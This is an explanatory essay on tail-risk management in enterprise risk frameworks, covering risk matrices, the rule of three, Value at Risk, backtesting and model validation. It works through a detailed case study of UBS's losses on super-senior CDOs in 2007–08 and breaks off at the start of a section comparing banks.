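# How Established Risk Frameworks Handled Tail Risks Before Major Institutional Failures, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI Developers

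## Tail risks and the frameworks built to manage them

A tail risk is a possible event of low probability and very high severity. The name comes from statistics, where extreme outcomes lie in the thin ends, or tails, of a curve showing the possible outcomes. A reactor meltdown is a tail risk for an electricity company, and a collapse in the value of assets that everyone considered safe might be one for a bank. Most managers will never face such an event in their careers, but a single one can do more damage than decades of ordinary losses, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

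Several large institutions had formal systems for managing risk in place when a tail event struck. The Swiss bank UBS had one before its losses on American mortgage securities in 2007, as did Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX, BP before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and the Japanese utility TEPCO before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, after regulators had rewritten the rules in response to the 2008 financial crisis. These histories matter to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies now write their own risk frameworks for dangers that have little or no track record.

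### Enterprise risk management

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide system for identifying, assessing, treating and reporting all material risks to senior management and the board. *Enterprise Risk Management* (Bromiley, McShane and colleagues, 2015), a review of the research, describes how companies used to split this work among departments. Finance handled currencies and interest rates, insurance handled natural catastrophes and liability, and operations handled quality and safety, each with its own tools. ERM, a term from the mid-1990s, treats all of these risks as one portfolio. If one division loses when the euro rises and another loses when it falls, the company as a whole may need no protection against these moves.

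Much of the vocabulary comes from two bodies, COSO and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). COSO is a committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines ERM as a process, run by the board, managers and staff, for identifying events that may affect the organisation and keeping risk within chosen limits, so as to give "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will reach its objectives. It has eight components. The revision, COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), has five components and twenty principles, and ties ERM more closely to strategy. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is the second edition of a 2009 standard and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO issues it as guidance and rules out its use for certification,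 so a company can adopt it without passing any test.

Both definitions tie risk to the organisation's own objectives. Harm to outsiders therefore counts as risk only to the extent that the organisation has made avoiding it an objective or expects to pay for it.

The two texts describe much the same cycle. A company first sets its objectives and decides how it will measure risk. It then identifies events that could keep it from meeting those objectives and assesses the likelihood and impact of each, both with no management response and with the existing one. Next, it decides how to treat each risk. COSO lists four choices: avoid the risk by giving up the activity, reduce it, share it (through insurance, say), or accept it. The company then monitors the risks, reports to executives and the board, and repeats the cycle when conditions change.

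The working document in these frameworks is the risk register, which lists each identified risk with its likelihood, severity, owner and planned response. Registers get long, so someone has to choose which risks the board sees. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide commissioned by COSO, gives an illustrative example of a company with 60 risks. Twelve fall in the red zone and go to executive leadership and the board. All twelve have a likelihood rating above 3 on a five-point scale, where 1 means once in a hundred years or less, so the board's list includes no rare events.

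A board's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it says it will accept, usually expressed through limits. A bank might cap its Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability, such as 99%. Limits constrain only measured risks, so a danger that nobody has quantified does not count against the appetite. Bromiley and colleagues add that researchers have largely ignored whether companies have a consistent risk appetite.

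The third mechanism is a division of duties called the three lines. In the 2020 version from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the first line is the managers and staff who deliver the product and take the associated risks. The second line is specialists who monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal auditors, who check both and answer to the board. The second line is in the most delicate position, because a chief risk officer who objects to a profitable business is still a colleague of the people running it. The IIA concedes that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to.

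It is hard to establish whether all this reduces losses. Bromiley and colleagues reviewed studies of ERM and company performance, found mixed results, and thought a general conclusion impossible. Firms choose whether to adopt ERM, so if well-run firms adopt it more often, it will look effective even if it does nothing. But ordinary performance figures may also understate the value of a system that helps mainly in exceptional years. The review notes that the IIA praised the mortgage lender Countrywide as an exemplar of ERM in 2007, the year before Countrywide faced bankruptcy. One failure proves little without a comparison to the lenders that survived, but it does show that a well-regarded framework is not enough to prevent failure.

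### Two risks on one matrix

Organisations usually rank the risks in a register with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact in which each cell has a colour or priority level. Many also rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The title of a scoring guide from Fleming College in Canada gives the formula: *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*.

Suppose a company has two risks on its register. One has a 50% chance each year of costing $2 million, and the other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $10 billion. The expected annual loss from each risk is its annual probability times the loss it would cause.

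| | Frequent, small | Rare, huge |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Loss if it happens | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Expected annual loss | $1 million | $10 million |
| Likelihood rating (1–5) | 5 | 1 |
| Impact rating (1–5) | 2 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 10 | 5 |

The likelihood ratings follow the illustrative scale in Curtis and Carey, where an event expected once in two years is rated 5. Curtis and Carey leave the dollar bands for impact blank for each company to fill in, so the impact rating of 2 assumes a company large enough to regard $2 million as minor.

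The rare risk costs ten times as much on average but gets half the score, because the scales are too coarse at their ends. Impact ratings stop at 5, so a loss of $100 billion would score the same as one of $10 billion. At Fleming College, the top financial band starts at $3.5 million. The lowest likelihood band can be just as broad. University of Massachusetts' *Risk Assessment* (2023) uses a four-point scale whose lowest band covers everything up to 25%. On a five-by-five matrix, an event rated 1 for likelihood scores at most 5 out of 25, so even the worst catastrophe can score the same as a trivial mishap that happens every year (5×1).

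In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) describes a fault called range compression, in which a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. By Cox's analysis, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in some cases. When more severe events tend to be less frequent, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random.

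A risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance would. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) shows this with a two-by-two grid. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the border between low and high at 0.5, and always add up to the same total, say 0.75. An event with severity 0.7 then has frequency 0.05. It falls in a medium cell because its severity is high and its frequency is low, and its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. An event with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. It falls in the low cell, but its risk is 0.14, four times as much. With these numbers every "medium" event carries less risk than every "low" one, so a manager who followed the matrix would do better choosing at random. Any industry that has worked to make its worst accidents rare will have hazards that roughly fit this pattern, in which more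 severe events are less frequent.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, which supports the point about compression. But the matrix kept the real infections in the right order between categories, and a reversal appeared only after the researchers generated extra data points. They favor keeping the matrix as one input to decisions rather than the basis for them.

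*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) argues for scrapping the risk matrix. Its ratings are ranks, like places in a race, and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. One of the paper's examples, taken from Cox, runs the opposite way from the table above. Under an American military standard, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour ranks below a leak of ten pounds once a week, although the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The matrix is therefore unreliable rather than consistently biased against rare events, and for tail risks that unreliability can have severe consequences.

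Two changes would partly fix this problem. If each band covered a factor of ten and the company added the ratings instead of multiplying them, the two risks in the table would be ranked in the right order, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Curtis and Carey warn that ratings are labels, unsuited to arithmetic, and suggest reviewing the ranking again by impact alone, which would at least help the company notice the $10 billion impact.

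Expected loss also doesn't show whether a company could pay for the loss if it happened. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $10 billion averages $10 million a year, which sounds affordable, but a company with $4 billion of equity could not pay the full $10 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most $4 billion, so their expected loss is $4 million a year. Creditors, victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Even a board that calculates the risk correctly may therefore have less reason to prevent the event than everyone else has.

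### What a clean record is worth

Krisper suggests using actual probabilities and ranges instead of ratings. A company can often get these from its own records for frequent losses, but those records contain no examples of a tail risk. A statistical result called the rule of three shows how little the company can infer from that absence.

Let *p* be the chance of the event in any one year, and suppose that *p* stays constant and the years are independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, so long a clean run would be a surprise of less than 1 in 20. So:

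(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this formula whenever they read about a series of more than 30 patients who had an operation without complications.

A single plant's record of 40 event-free years supports only the claim that the annual probability is below about 7.5%. Fifty such plants together have 2,000 facility-years, which lowers the bound to 0.15%, or roughly 1 in 670. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires *n* = 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 event-free facility-years, equivalent to a thousand plants running for thirty years. Even that calculation is optimistic, because plants differ, the same wave can hit neighbouring plants on a coast, and a major design change makes the older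 years much less informative.

The true figure may be far below this upper bound. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a working estimate when nothing has happened yet. For the plant with 40 clean years, this gives 1%, which is well below the 7.5% bound but still a hundred times 1 in 10,000.

A claim of 1 in 10,000 may still be true, but the support for it has to come from something other than the operating record, such as a physical model, component tests, geological evidence or expert judgement. Judgement alone is a weak basis. Bromiley and colleagues cite a study in which business managers were 90% sure of the ranges they gave, but the ranges contained the true value only 42% to 62% of the time. A very small probability in a risk register is therefore nearly always the output of a model, and its reliability depends on how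 good the model is and who has checked it.

### The four-question test

An institution can therefore mishandle a tail risk in quite different ways, and the four-question test distinguishes them better than the phrase "poor risk management" does. The questions are whether the institution identified the risk, whether it sized the risk correctly, whether the assessment reached someone with authority, and whether that person acted on it in time.

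Risk identification can leave tail risks unrecorded because workshops and interviews draw on what participants have seen, and few of them have seen a tail event. Krisper acknowledges that a missing factor is hard to detect with quantitative methods too, so better calculations would not solve the problem.

A company can also identify a risk but misjudge its size. This can happen when it relies on a risk matrix, a short historical record, or a measure of a different risk. Curtis and Carey suggest that an oil field services company might use lost-time injuries to compare its safety risk with its peers'. Those injuries come mostly from everyday accidents to workers, and a site with very few of them can still be close to an explosion. If an event estimated at 1 in 1,000 happens, that does not prove the estimate wrong. The estimate should be judged against the evidence the institution had at the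 time or could have obtained with reasonable effort.

A sound risk estimate can still be lost or distorted before it reaches senior decision-makers. In one form of this, which the organisation theorists March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, people at lower levels know the doubts about an estimate, but those doubts drop out of the discussion as the decision moves up the hierarchy. Bromiley and colleagues suggest that this may have happened with Wall Street's risk models, whose builders perhaps recognised limitations that were not passed on. A rule that sends only twelve of sixty risks to the board can have a similar effect by design.

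The people in charge may also know about a risk and do nothing, or act too late. Prevention costs money now, and its benefit is that something doesn't happen, possibly during a successor's tenure. COSO lists management's ability to override ERM as one of the limits of ERM. Action can also fail to have the intended effect. In a note to its definition of a control, ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

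A framework fails if it fails on any one of the four questions. If it succeeded on each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Each failure also needs a different remedy. More modelling does not help if the board already has the right estimate but will not spend the money, and a bolder board still cannot act on a risk that its staff never listed. An early failure also hides later ones, because if nobody estimated the risk correctly, it is impossible to know whether the board would have acted on the right figure.

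## Bank model validation before 2008 and the losses at UBS

By 2007 large banks relied on models to set trading limits, calculate how much capital regulators required, and value securities that rarely traded. They had also developed model validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check that it is sound and fit for its use. UBS had both models and validators, but it still wrote down its assets by about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by its home regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. Most of the writedowns were on securities backed by American mortgages, and about half of the total loss came from bonds that UBS had considered almost free of risk.

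### Value at Risk

UBS measured its trading risk mainly by VaR. Let *L* be the loss on a portfolio over the next day. The 99% daily VaR is the smallest amount *v* for which

P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 0.01

A bank with a 99% daily VaR of $3 million should lose more than $3 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

To calculate VaR from historical data, a bank can apply the market moves from each of the last 500 trading days to its current portfolio and rank the 500 resulting losses. One percent of 500 is five, so five losses may exceed the VaR, and the VaR is the sixth largest. If the six largest losses are $9 million, $6 million, $5 million, $4 million, $3.5 million and $3 million, the VaR is $3 million.

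Suppose the worst of those days had cost $900 million instead of $9 million. The sixth-largest loss would be the same, so the VaR would still be $3 million. VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begins and doesn't measure how bad those days get. An asset that loses nothing on 995 days out of 1,000 and $1 billion on each of the other five has a 99% VaR of zero.

Expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the threshold, would reflect the change, rising in the example from $5.5 million to about $184 million. But it would be no better than VaR if the 500 days contained no very bad day.

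Another common method assumes that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero. The 99% VaR is then about 2.33 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary. A $100 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% has a VaR of $2.33 million. If a long calm period halves the standard deviation, the VaR halves too, although the bank holds the same assets. A trader with a VaR limit of $2.33 million can then hold twice as much without any decision by the board.

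UBS acknowledged in a report to shareholders on the crisis (UBS, 2010) that most of the data behind its models covered only the previous five years. Those years had been unusually stable, so the models projected small price moves. But five years without a housing crash are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual crash probability as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

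### Backtesting

Banks test VaR with backtests, which compare each day's trading result with the VaR calculated from the previous day's positions and count the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger than VaR. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year (1% of 250).

In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, began using this count to place each bank's model in a green, yellow or red zone. A bank had to hold capital against trading losses equal to its ten-day VaR times a multiplier of at least 3, and too many exceptions raised the multiplier. The last column of the table gives the chance that a perfectly accurate model ends the year in each zone, if exceptions are independent from day to day.

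| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Consequence | Chance with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | Multiplier stays at 3 | 89% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Multiplier rises in steps, from 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% |
| Red | 10 or more | Multiplier rises to 4, and the supervisor presumes the model is faulty | About 1 in 4,000 |

The threshold of five exceptions still applied in 2021. When UBS had four that year, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4* that a fifth within twelve months would raise the bank's multiplier under Swiss rules.

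The test often passes models that are moderately wrong. If losses have a 2% chance of exceeding a model's 99% VaR each day, twice what it should be, the bank still has about a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones, and a year of data is too little to avoid both errors.

In the third quarter of 2007, UBS had 16 VAR exceptions at the 99% level. An accurate model would produce fewer than one a quarter, and ten in a year are enough for the red zone. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) reports seven exceptions at 99% for Credit Suisse. At 95%, where about three a quarter are normal, it reports ten for Bear Stearns and three for Lehman Brothers. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* also reports that UBS had the highest count.

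They were UBS's first exceptions since 1998. An accurate 99% VaR should have produced about 21 exceptions over the roughly 2,100 trading days from the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007. If the days are independent, the chance of none is less than one in a billion. UBS's VaR was apparently too high for ordinary days, and then far too low when the crisis came. The Basel zones penalise only an excess of exceptions, so a bank with none stayed in the green zone.

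### What validation was supposed to involve

Backtesting is only one way to check a model. In May 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, set out a fuller approach in a bulletin titled *Model Validation*. The bulletin did not bind the UBS group in Switzerland, and American regulators issued newer guidance in 2011 and 2026. But it is a good statement of what a competent bank could have known to do before the crisis.

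The OCC divided a model into three components. The inputs are data and assumptions. The processing component is the theory and the computer code that turns inputs into estimates. The reports carry those estimates to the people who make decisions. An error in any of the three can make the result useless, so a bank should examine each of them, using three procedures as circumstances require:

- an independent review of whether the model is logically and conceptually sound
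- a comparison with other models
- a comparison of the model's predictions with what later happened

The OCC wanted the people who validate a model to be as independent as possible of those who built it. It expected them to document their tests before anyone used the model, and it expected internal audit to verify that no model went into use without the validators' formal approval. It also wanted banks to control later changes to models, because a modest change in assumptions can hide a trading loss or a breached limit from senior managers.

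Two of the bulletin's warnings are directly relevant to UBS. The OCC warned that some banks assumed models bought from outside vendors needed no validation because they had "met the market test", but banks that checked vendor models often found material errors. It also warned that decision-makers often mistake a risk estimate for the worst case, when the bank could always lose more under some plausible conditions. The OCC recommended that reports include sensitivity analyses, which show how the estimate changes when the main assumptions do.

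The OCC's guidance was less useful for rare events. The OCC wanted banks to compare estimates with outcomes "particularly when a model has been in use for a reasonable period". This works for a mortgage prepayment model, which a bank can check every month. For a loss that might come once in several decades, no reasonable period is long enough, so validation has to rely on the first two procedures.

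American rules for trading risk contained similar requirements. The Federal Reserve listed stress tests, VaR backtesting, an annual independent review of risk systems, and a risk-control unit that reports directly to senior management. UBS stated in its *Annual Report 2007* that qualified staff validated every valuation model before use, independently of the area that created it, and reviewed it periodically afterwards. Where possible, they also compared the model's valuations with the prices of similar instruments and with the amounts UBS eventually received. By its own account, UBS therefore had all three procedures in place, at least for the models it used to value its holdings.

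The same accounts include an estimate that less favourable assumptions would have reduced the value of UBS's holdings at the end of 2006 by about CHF 1 billion. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* puts the bank's 2007 writedowns on subprime assets at $18.7 billion. The first figure measures uncertainty about what the holdings were worth at the time, not how far their value could later fall. Using it as a guide to how much UBS could lose on its models would have been the mistake that the OCC described.

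### From mortgages to super-senior tranches

A bank that makes a mortgage loan can keep it and collect the payments for thirty years, or sell it. In a securitisation, a financial firm buys thousands of loans, places them in a separate legal entity, and has that entity issue bonds. The homeowners' payments go to the bondholders. The original lender gets its money back and can lend again. Because it now loses little if the borrower defaults, it has less reason to check the borrower's income.

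The bonds come in layers called tranches. If some homeowners default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses first, and in return it pays the highest interest. Once it is worth nothing, the next tranche up begins to lose, and so on, so the top tranche loses money only after all the others are worth nothing. Rating agencies therefore gave the top tranche their best grade, AAA, even when the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak finances. In a typical subprime deal described by UBS, about 80% of the bonds were rated AAA, about 10% were rated AA, and 3–6%, near the bottom, were rated BBB.

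The BBB slices were harder to sell, so banks securitised them again. They pooled BBB bonds from many different mortgage pools in a new entity, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and issued new tranches from it. The top layer, the super-senior tranche, made up some 50–60% of the CDO and ranked above even its ordinary AAA bonds. The tranches below would absorb losses of up to roughly 40% of the CDO before the super-senior tranche lost anything. Investors therefore regarded the super-senior tranche as practically riskless, and it paid very little interest.

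The cushion was less protective than it looked. Suppose each BBB bond absorbs its mortgage pool's losses between 5% and 9%, so that it is untouched if the pool loses 5% and worthless if the pool loses 9%. Suppose also that the super-senior tranche is the top 60% of the CDO and that every pool suffers the same loss.

| Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB bonds | Loss on the super-senior tranche |
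|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 7% | 50% | 17% |
| 8% | 75% | 58% |
| 9% | 100% | 100% |

The supposedly safest part of the CDO goes from intact to worthless as mortgage losses rise from 6.6% to 9% of the money lent.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that all pools lose money together. If pools failed independently, perhaps because one town lost its main employer, only a few of the BBB bonds would fail in any year and a 40% cushion would be ample. But the BBB bonds in a subprime CDO all depended on American house prices. A national fall would hit them at the same time, and because each was a thin slice, each could lose everything. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission similarly noted that lower tranches can erode suddenly in a deteriorating market, so an AAA rating on a super-senior CDO is not equivalent to one on a corporate or government bond. It added that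 the rating agencies had not allowed for this sensitivity either.

Later prices and downgrades showed that AAA ratings could be very misleading. AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2007 traded at half their face value by mid-2008, according to Heitfield (2017). Standard & Poor's downgraded 27% by value of the American mortgage bonds from 2005–07 that it had originally rated AAA. These AAA bonds were the top layers of ordinary securitisations, and CDOs built from the lower layers fared worse.

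### How UBS came to hold $50 billion of them

UBS's investment bank had a CDO desk that bought mortgage bonds, held them in a "warehouse", packaged them into CDOs and sold the tranches. The super-senior tranches yielded so little that they were hard to sell, so the desk kept them. When the crisis began, UBS held $50 billion of super-senior CDOs. It eventually wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, its largest single source of loss. Most of the other $21.1 billion or so of losses came from the unit that managed the group's cash and from Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM), an in-house investment business created in 2005.

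UBS's desk chose to buy many of its super-senior bonds and was not simply stuck with unsold stock. It bought $20.8 billion of the $50 billion from other institutions, a figure Salmon picked out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* from the bank's April 2008 shareholder report. That report, about fifty pages long, summarised a confidential report of some 700 pages to UBS's regulator.

Cheap funding made the bonds attractive. UBS had an AA+ credit rating and could borrow at low rates, and until the summer of 2007 it lent the money to its trading desks on the same terms whatever they bought with it. A desk could therefore earn a small margin on an apparently riskless bond, but it needed a large position to make much money. At an assumed margin of 0.2% a year, a $50 billion position would earn $100 million a year. The eventual write-downs equaled more than 200 years of that income.

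UBS's board had a conservative risk appetite, and senior managers repeatedly turned down the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for particular loans to heavily indebted companies. After losing heavily on commercial mortgages in Switzerland in the 1990s, UBS preferred securities that it thought it could sell quickly. But the board also set the investment bank ambitious growth targets, and the bank wanted to catch up with competitors in bond trading. A desk under pressure to grow but constrained by risk limits had a strong incentive to move into assets whose measured risk was close to zero, and the board's caution probably strengthened that incentive.

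The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the managers responsible saw each CDO deal as reducing UBS's risk. This was because the bank did not hedge bonds while it held them in the warehouse, but bought protection on the super-senior tranche it kept once the desk had turned them into a CDO. The managers were also not worried that the market depended on a few banks, including UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, to hold the tranches that outside investors did not want.

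### A full hedge that covered 3%

UBS protected its super-senior tranches in two main ways. It insured some of them in full, largely with specialist bond insurers known as monolines. This protection depended on the monolines' ability to pay, and a monoline that had insured many CDOs would be least able to pay when CDOs fell in value. UBS did not take that into account when it assessed these insurers.

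For the largest group, UBS used a cheaper arrangement that it called an Amplified Mortgage Portfolio, or AMPS. It bought protection against typically only the first 2–4% of losses. According to the passages of the shareholder report that Salmon quotes, this range came from statistical analysis of past price movements, which had indicated that such protection would cover any loss on the position. The desk therefore considered the position fully hedged. By the end of 2007, the AMPS trades accounted for about 63% of all super-senior losses.

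Take a position of $100 with protection against the first 3% of losses. If its price falls by 2%, the protection pays $2 and UBS loses nothing. If the price falls by 3%, UBS still loses nothing. Beyond that UBS bears every further dollar:

Loss to UBS = fall in value − $3

A 40% fall costs $40. The protection pays $3, and UBS loses $37.

UBS's reports to senior management showed positions net of hedges, so the fully hedged position in this example appeared as zero before the fall, yet the bank lost $37 on it. The example's 40% fall is close to the actual write-downs, which were $21.7 billion on $50 billion, or 43%.

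The same positions were also "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the VaR in the bank's main risk reports, and they required little regulatory capital. The historical data contained no sharp fall in AAA prices, and the hedge covered the small falls it did contain, so the positions had zero risk by every measure that managers looked at. A cap on face value would have limited the positions regardless of what the models showed, but most of the businesses involved had no such cap.

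A stress test should have helped here, because it calculates losses under a severe scenario, however unlikely that scenario is. Stress testing was the main risk tool of UBS's Group Executive Board, the committee of top managers. But the scenarios were based on historical statistics, and UBS had discarded more aggressive parameters as unrealistic. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the scenarios enough. Other banks' stress tests had the same problem.

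That decision defeats the purpose of stress testing, because a test limited to scenarios that seem likely on recent evidence depends on the same short history as VaR and can't correct for what VaR misses.

### Which validation procedure could have caught the error

Backtesting could not have exposed the fault in time, because it depends on losses occurring, and these bonds lost almost nothing in calm markets. So UBS's clean backtesting record since 1998 was no evidence about their risk. The 16 exceptions in the third quarter were strong evidence, but by then the bank owned the bonds and could no longer sell them at an acceptable price.

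In the first quarter of 2007, DRCM wrote down its mortgage securities by CHF 150 million. Its hedges covered only part of the losses, and UBS announced in May that it would close the business. The shortfall was a reason to examine the CDO desk's hedges as well, because super-senior CDOs consisted of slices of the same kind of mortgage pool, although a defender of the desk could reasonably have objected that DRCM held lower-rated assets.

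Comparison with other models might or might not have caught the error. The most obvious comparison was with the AAA rating, which would have confirmed the error. A rating is also the output of an outside model, much like the vendor models in the OCC's bulletin, and UBS relied on it without enough information of its own about the underlying loans. Its risk systems lacked adequate data even on the year in which borrowers had taken out their mortgages.

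But a validator could also have compared risk figures from UBS's own business units. UBS later disclosed that the units used no common system for assessing mortgage securities and assigned different risks to the same positions, so the comparison would have shown a disagreement that needed explaining.

A bank could also check its model against market prices, which the OCC called the "True Model." The ABX indexes tracked the price of subprime mortgage risk, and from the beginning of 2007 UBS's bond research group treated the choice between models and ABX prices as a question of overriding importance. Prices for BBB risk were especially relevant because these CDOs contained BBB bonds. If those prices implied a 30% loss on the bonds, that loss would have used up three-quarters of the 40% cushion under the super-senior tranche. This comparison might have given UBS several months' warning. However,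 market prices can overreact, and a desk whose model showed no loss would have argued that they had.

Independent review of soundness was the most promising procedure, and it required no forecast of the housing market. A reviewer only needed an ordinary sensitivity analysis to work out what UBS would lose if the price fell by more than the protection covered. If all $50 billion had carried 3% protection, for example, a 10% fall would have cost UBS $3.5 billion, roughly a third of its 2006 profit. The analysis would have shown that the contract itself covered very little, and that the "fully hedged" label depended on large falls being unlikely, a judgment based on a few good years.

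The hedge's limit of 2–4% was in the contract from the first day, so it could be known before the crisis. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold or how quickly, which may well be true of its timing and scale.

UBS's approval process made such a review less likely. The bank assessed AMPS trades one at a time, often after the desk had acquired the bonds. Each trade looked much like the last, and refusing it would have left UBS holding an unprotected position. The regulator thought that, given the volumes, UBS should have put the whole activity through its approval process for new business, which might have led to a ceiling on face value. UBS was preparing to do this in mid-2007 but dropped the plan when the market collapsed.

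UBS's validators may also have defined a model too narrowly. The bank's account of independent validation concerned valuation models, which estimate what an asset is worth today. The belief that 3% protection was enough came from a statistical analysis behind a hedging method, and it affected how the bank reported net positions. A team could have checked the valuation mathematics properly without examining that analysis or the reporting rule. The OCC addressed this kind of gap by insisting that banks validate reports as well as calculations. If UBS's reports had shown the gross amount next to the net one, senior managers would have seen the $50 billion.

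### Whether the controllers looked away

One explanation for the losses is that people at UBS knew about the danger but kept quiet to protect their bonuses. The Sunday Telegraph (2008) reported that staff throughout the company had ignored repeated warnings and that short-term riches had weakened UBS's prudent culture. UBS conceded that its pay system rewarded revenue without enough regard for risk.

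The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no sign that managers had deliberately harmed the bank or had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for higher bonuses. It also found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions trusted UBS's risk controls, and internal reports to senior management stayed optimistic until the middle of 2007.

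This evidence is limited because the investigation built on UBS's own inquiry and on conversations with the people responsible, who had good reason to describe themselves as mistaken. The regulator had itself considered UBS a well-run bank with suitable controls, as had the Federal Reserve, and UBS's auditor, Ernst & Young, had raised no objection that pointed to the problem. None of these bodies would have gained from a finding that the danger was obvious.

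People's actions at the time are better evidence than their later statements, and those actions mostly support the regulator. The CDO desk added super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007. At the end of May, managers of the bond business wrote a paper forecasting considerable growth in securitisation and a need for substantially higher VaR limits. A trader who wants one more bonus might behave this way even while expecting a crash, but it is harder to explain why a whole chain of managers and controllers would, when many of them stood to lose their jobs.

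UBS's controls were weak, even if staff sincerely believed the positions were safe. Traders wanted quick approvals and found risk reviews tedious, and the regulator observed that controllers tended to do them as quickly and sparingly as possible. According to Lanka Business Online, UBS's shareholder report acknowledged that its market risk control team had not sufficiently "challenge[d]" the CDO desk even as its subprime holdings grew. This could happen without anyone concealing anything, because a controller who believes a position has no risk has little reason to argue about it.

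The regulator found that UBS's failure to assess and limit these positions breached the Swiss legal requirement of proper business conduct, but it took no action against individual members of the bank's governing bodies.

### The four questions applied to UBS

UBS identified part of the risk. Its bond managers saw that the American housing market was weakening, and its researchers gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But those researchers did not expect AAA securities to be affected and gave no warning about them. When a senior committee, the Group Risk Subcommittee, discussed the losses at DRCM, the internal auditors mentioned that the layers beneath a super-senior tranche could erode quickly. This mechanism later cost the bank $21.7 billion, but the auditors apparently did not quantify it.

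UBS's decisive failure was misjudging the size of the risk. Its historical data covered too short a period and the ratings were misleading, but UBS also had better evidence available. It could read the terms of its own hedges and see the ABX prices, and it had harsher stress parameters that it chose to discard. The crash exposed an estimate that was already bad before August 2007, judged by the evidence an institution could have obtained with reasonable effort.

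This was largely why escalation failed. The top committees received the numbers they were supposed to receive, but those numbers were wrong. Senior management did not receive a concise overview of the bank's total subprime positions. When UBS added up its exposure to the American mortgage market in August 2007, it had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose value if the market fell and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain. The investment bank's leaders understood the scale of the problem only at the end of July, and the chairman's office and the Group Executive Board learned of it on 6 August.

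This was partly a choice. The possible loss was difficult to estimate correctly, but UBS could have given the board the bonds' gross face value of $50 billion without any model. Even a director who knew nothing about CDOs might have asked why a desk held such a large position.

We cannot know whether UBS's leaders would have acted on an accurate estimate, but there is some evidence of how they used the information they had. Senior managers had been discussing the rapid growth of the balance sheet since 2005. In March 2007 the Group Risk Subcommittee rejected, for the time being, a request for hard limits on the balance sheet and asked the group treasurer to keep working on a more sensitive way of charging the businesses for funds. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission regarded the absence of limits as a legitimate business judgement. That seems fair to the people involved, given the reports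 they had. But the absence of limits was a serious weakness in the design of UBS's controls, because a balance-sheet limit was one of the few controls that would have worked even if the risk models were wrong.

A limit in March might have stopped the desk from adding more bonds in the following months, though it would not have removed those UBS already owned. Some competitors had begun to cut their exposure as early as the third quarter of 2006.

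The subcommittee also responded sensibly to the losses at DRCM. It asked for an in-depth analysis, known within the bank as the "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank had similar risks on its own books, and it had the authority to act on the findings. UBS introduced hard balance-sheet limits in mid-2007. The results of the Deep Dive arrived after the crisis had begun.

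## Why some banks lost less than others in 2007 and 2008

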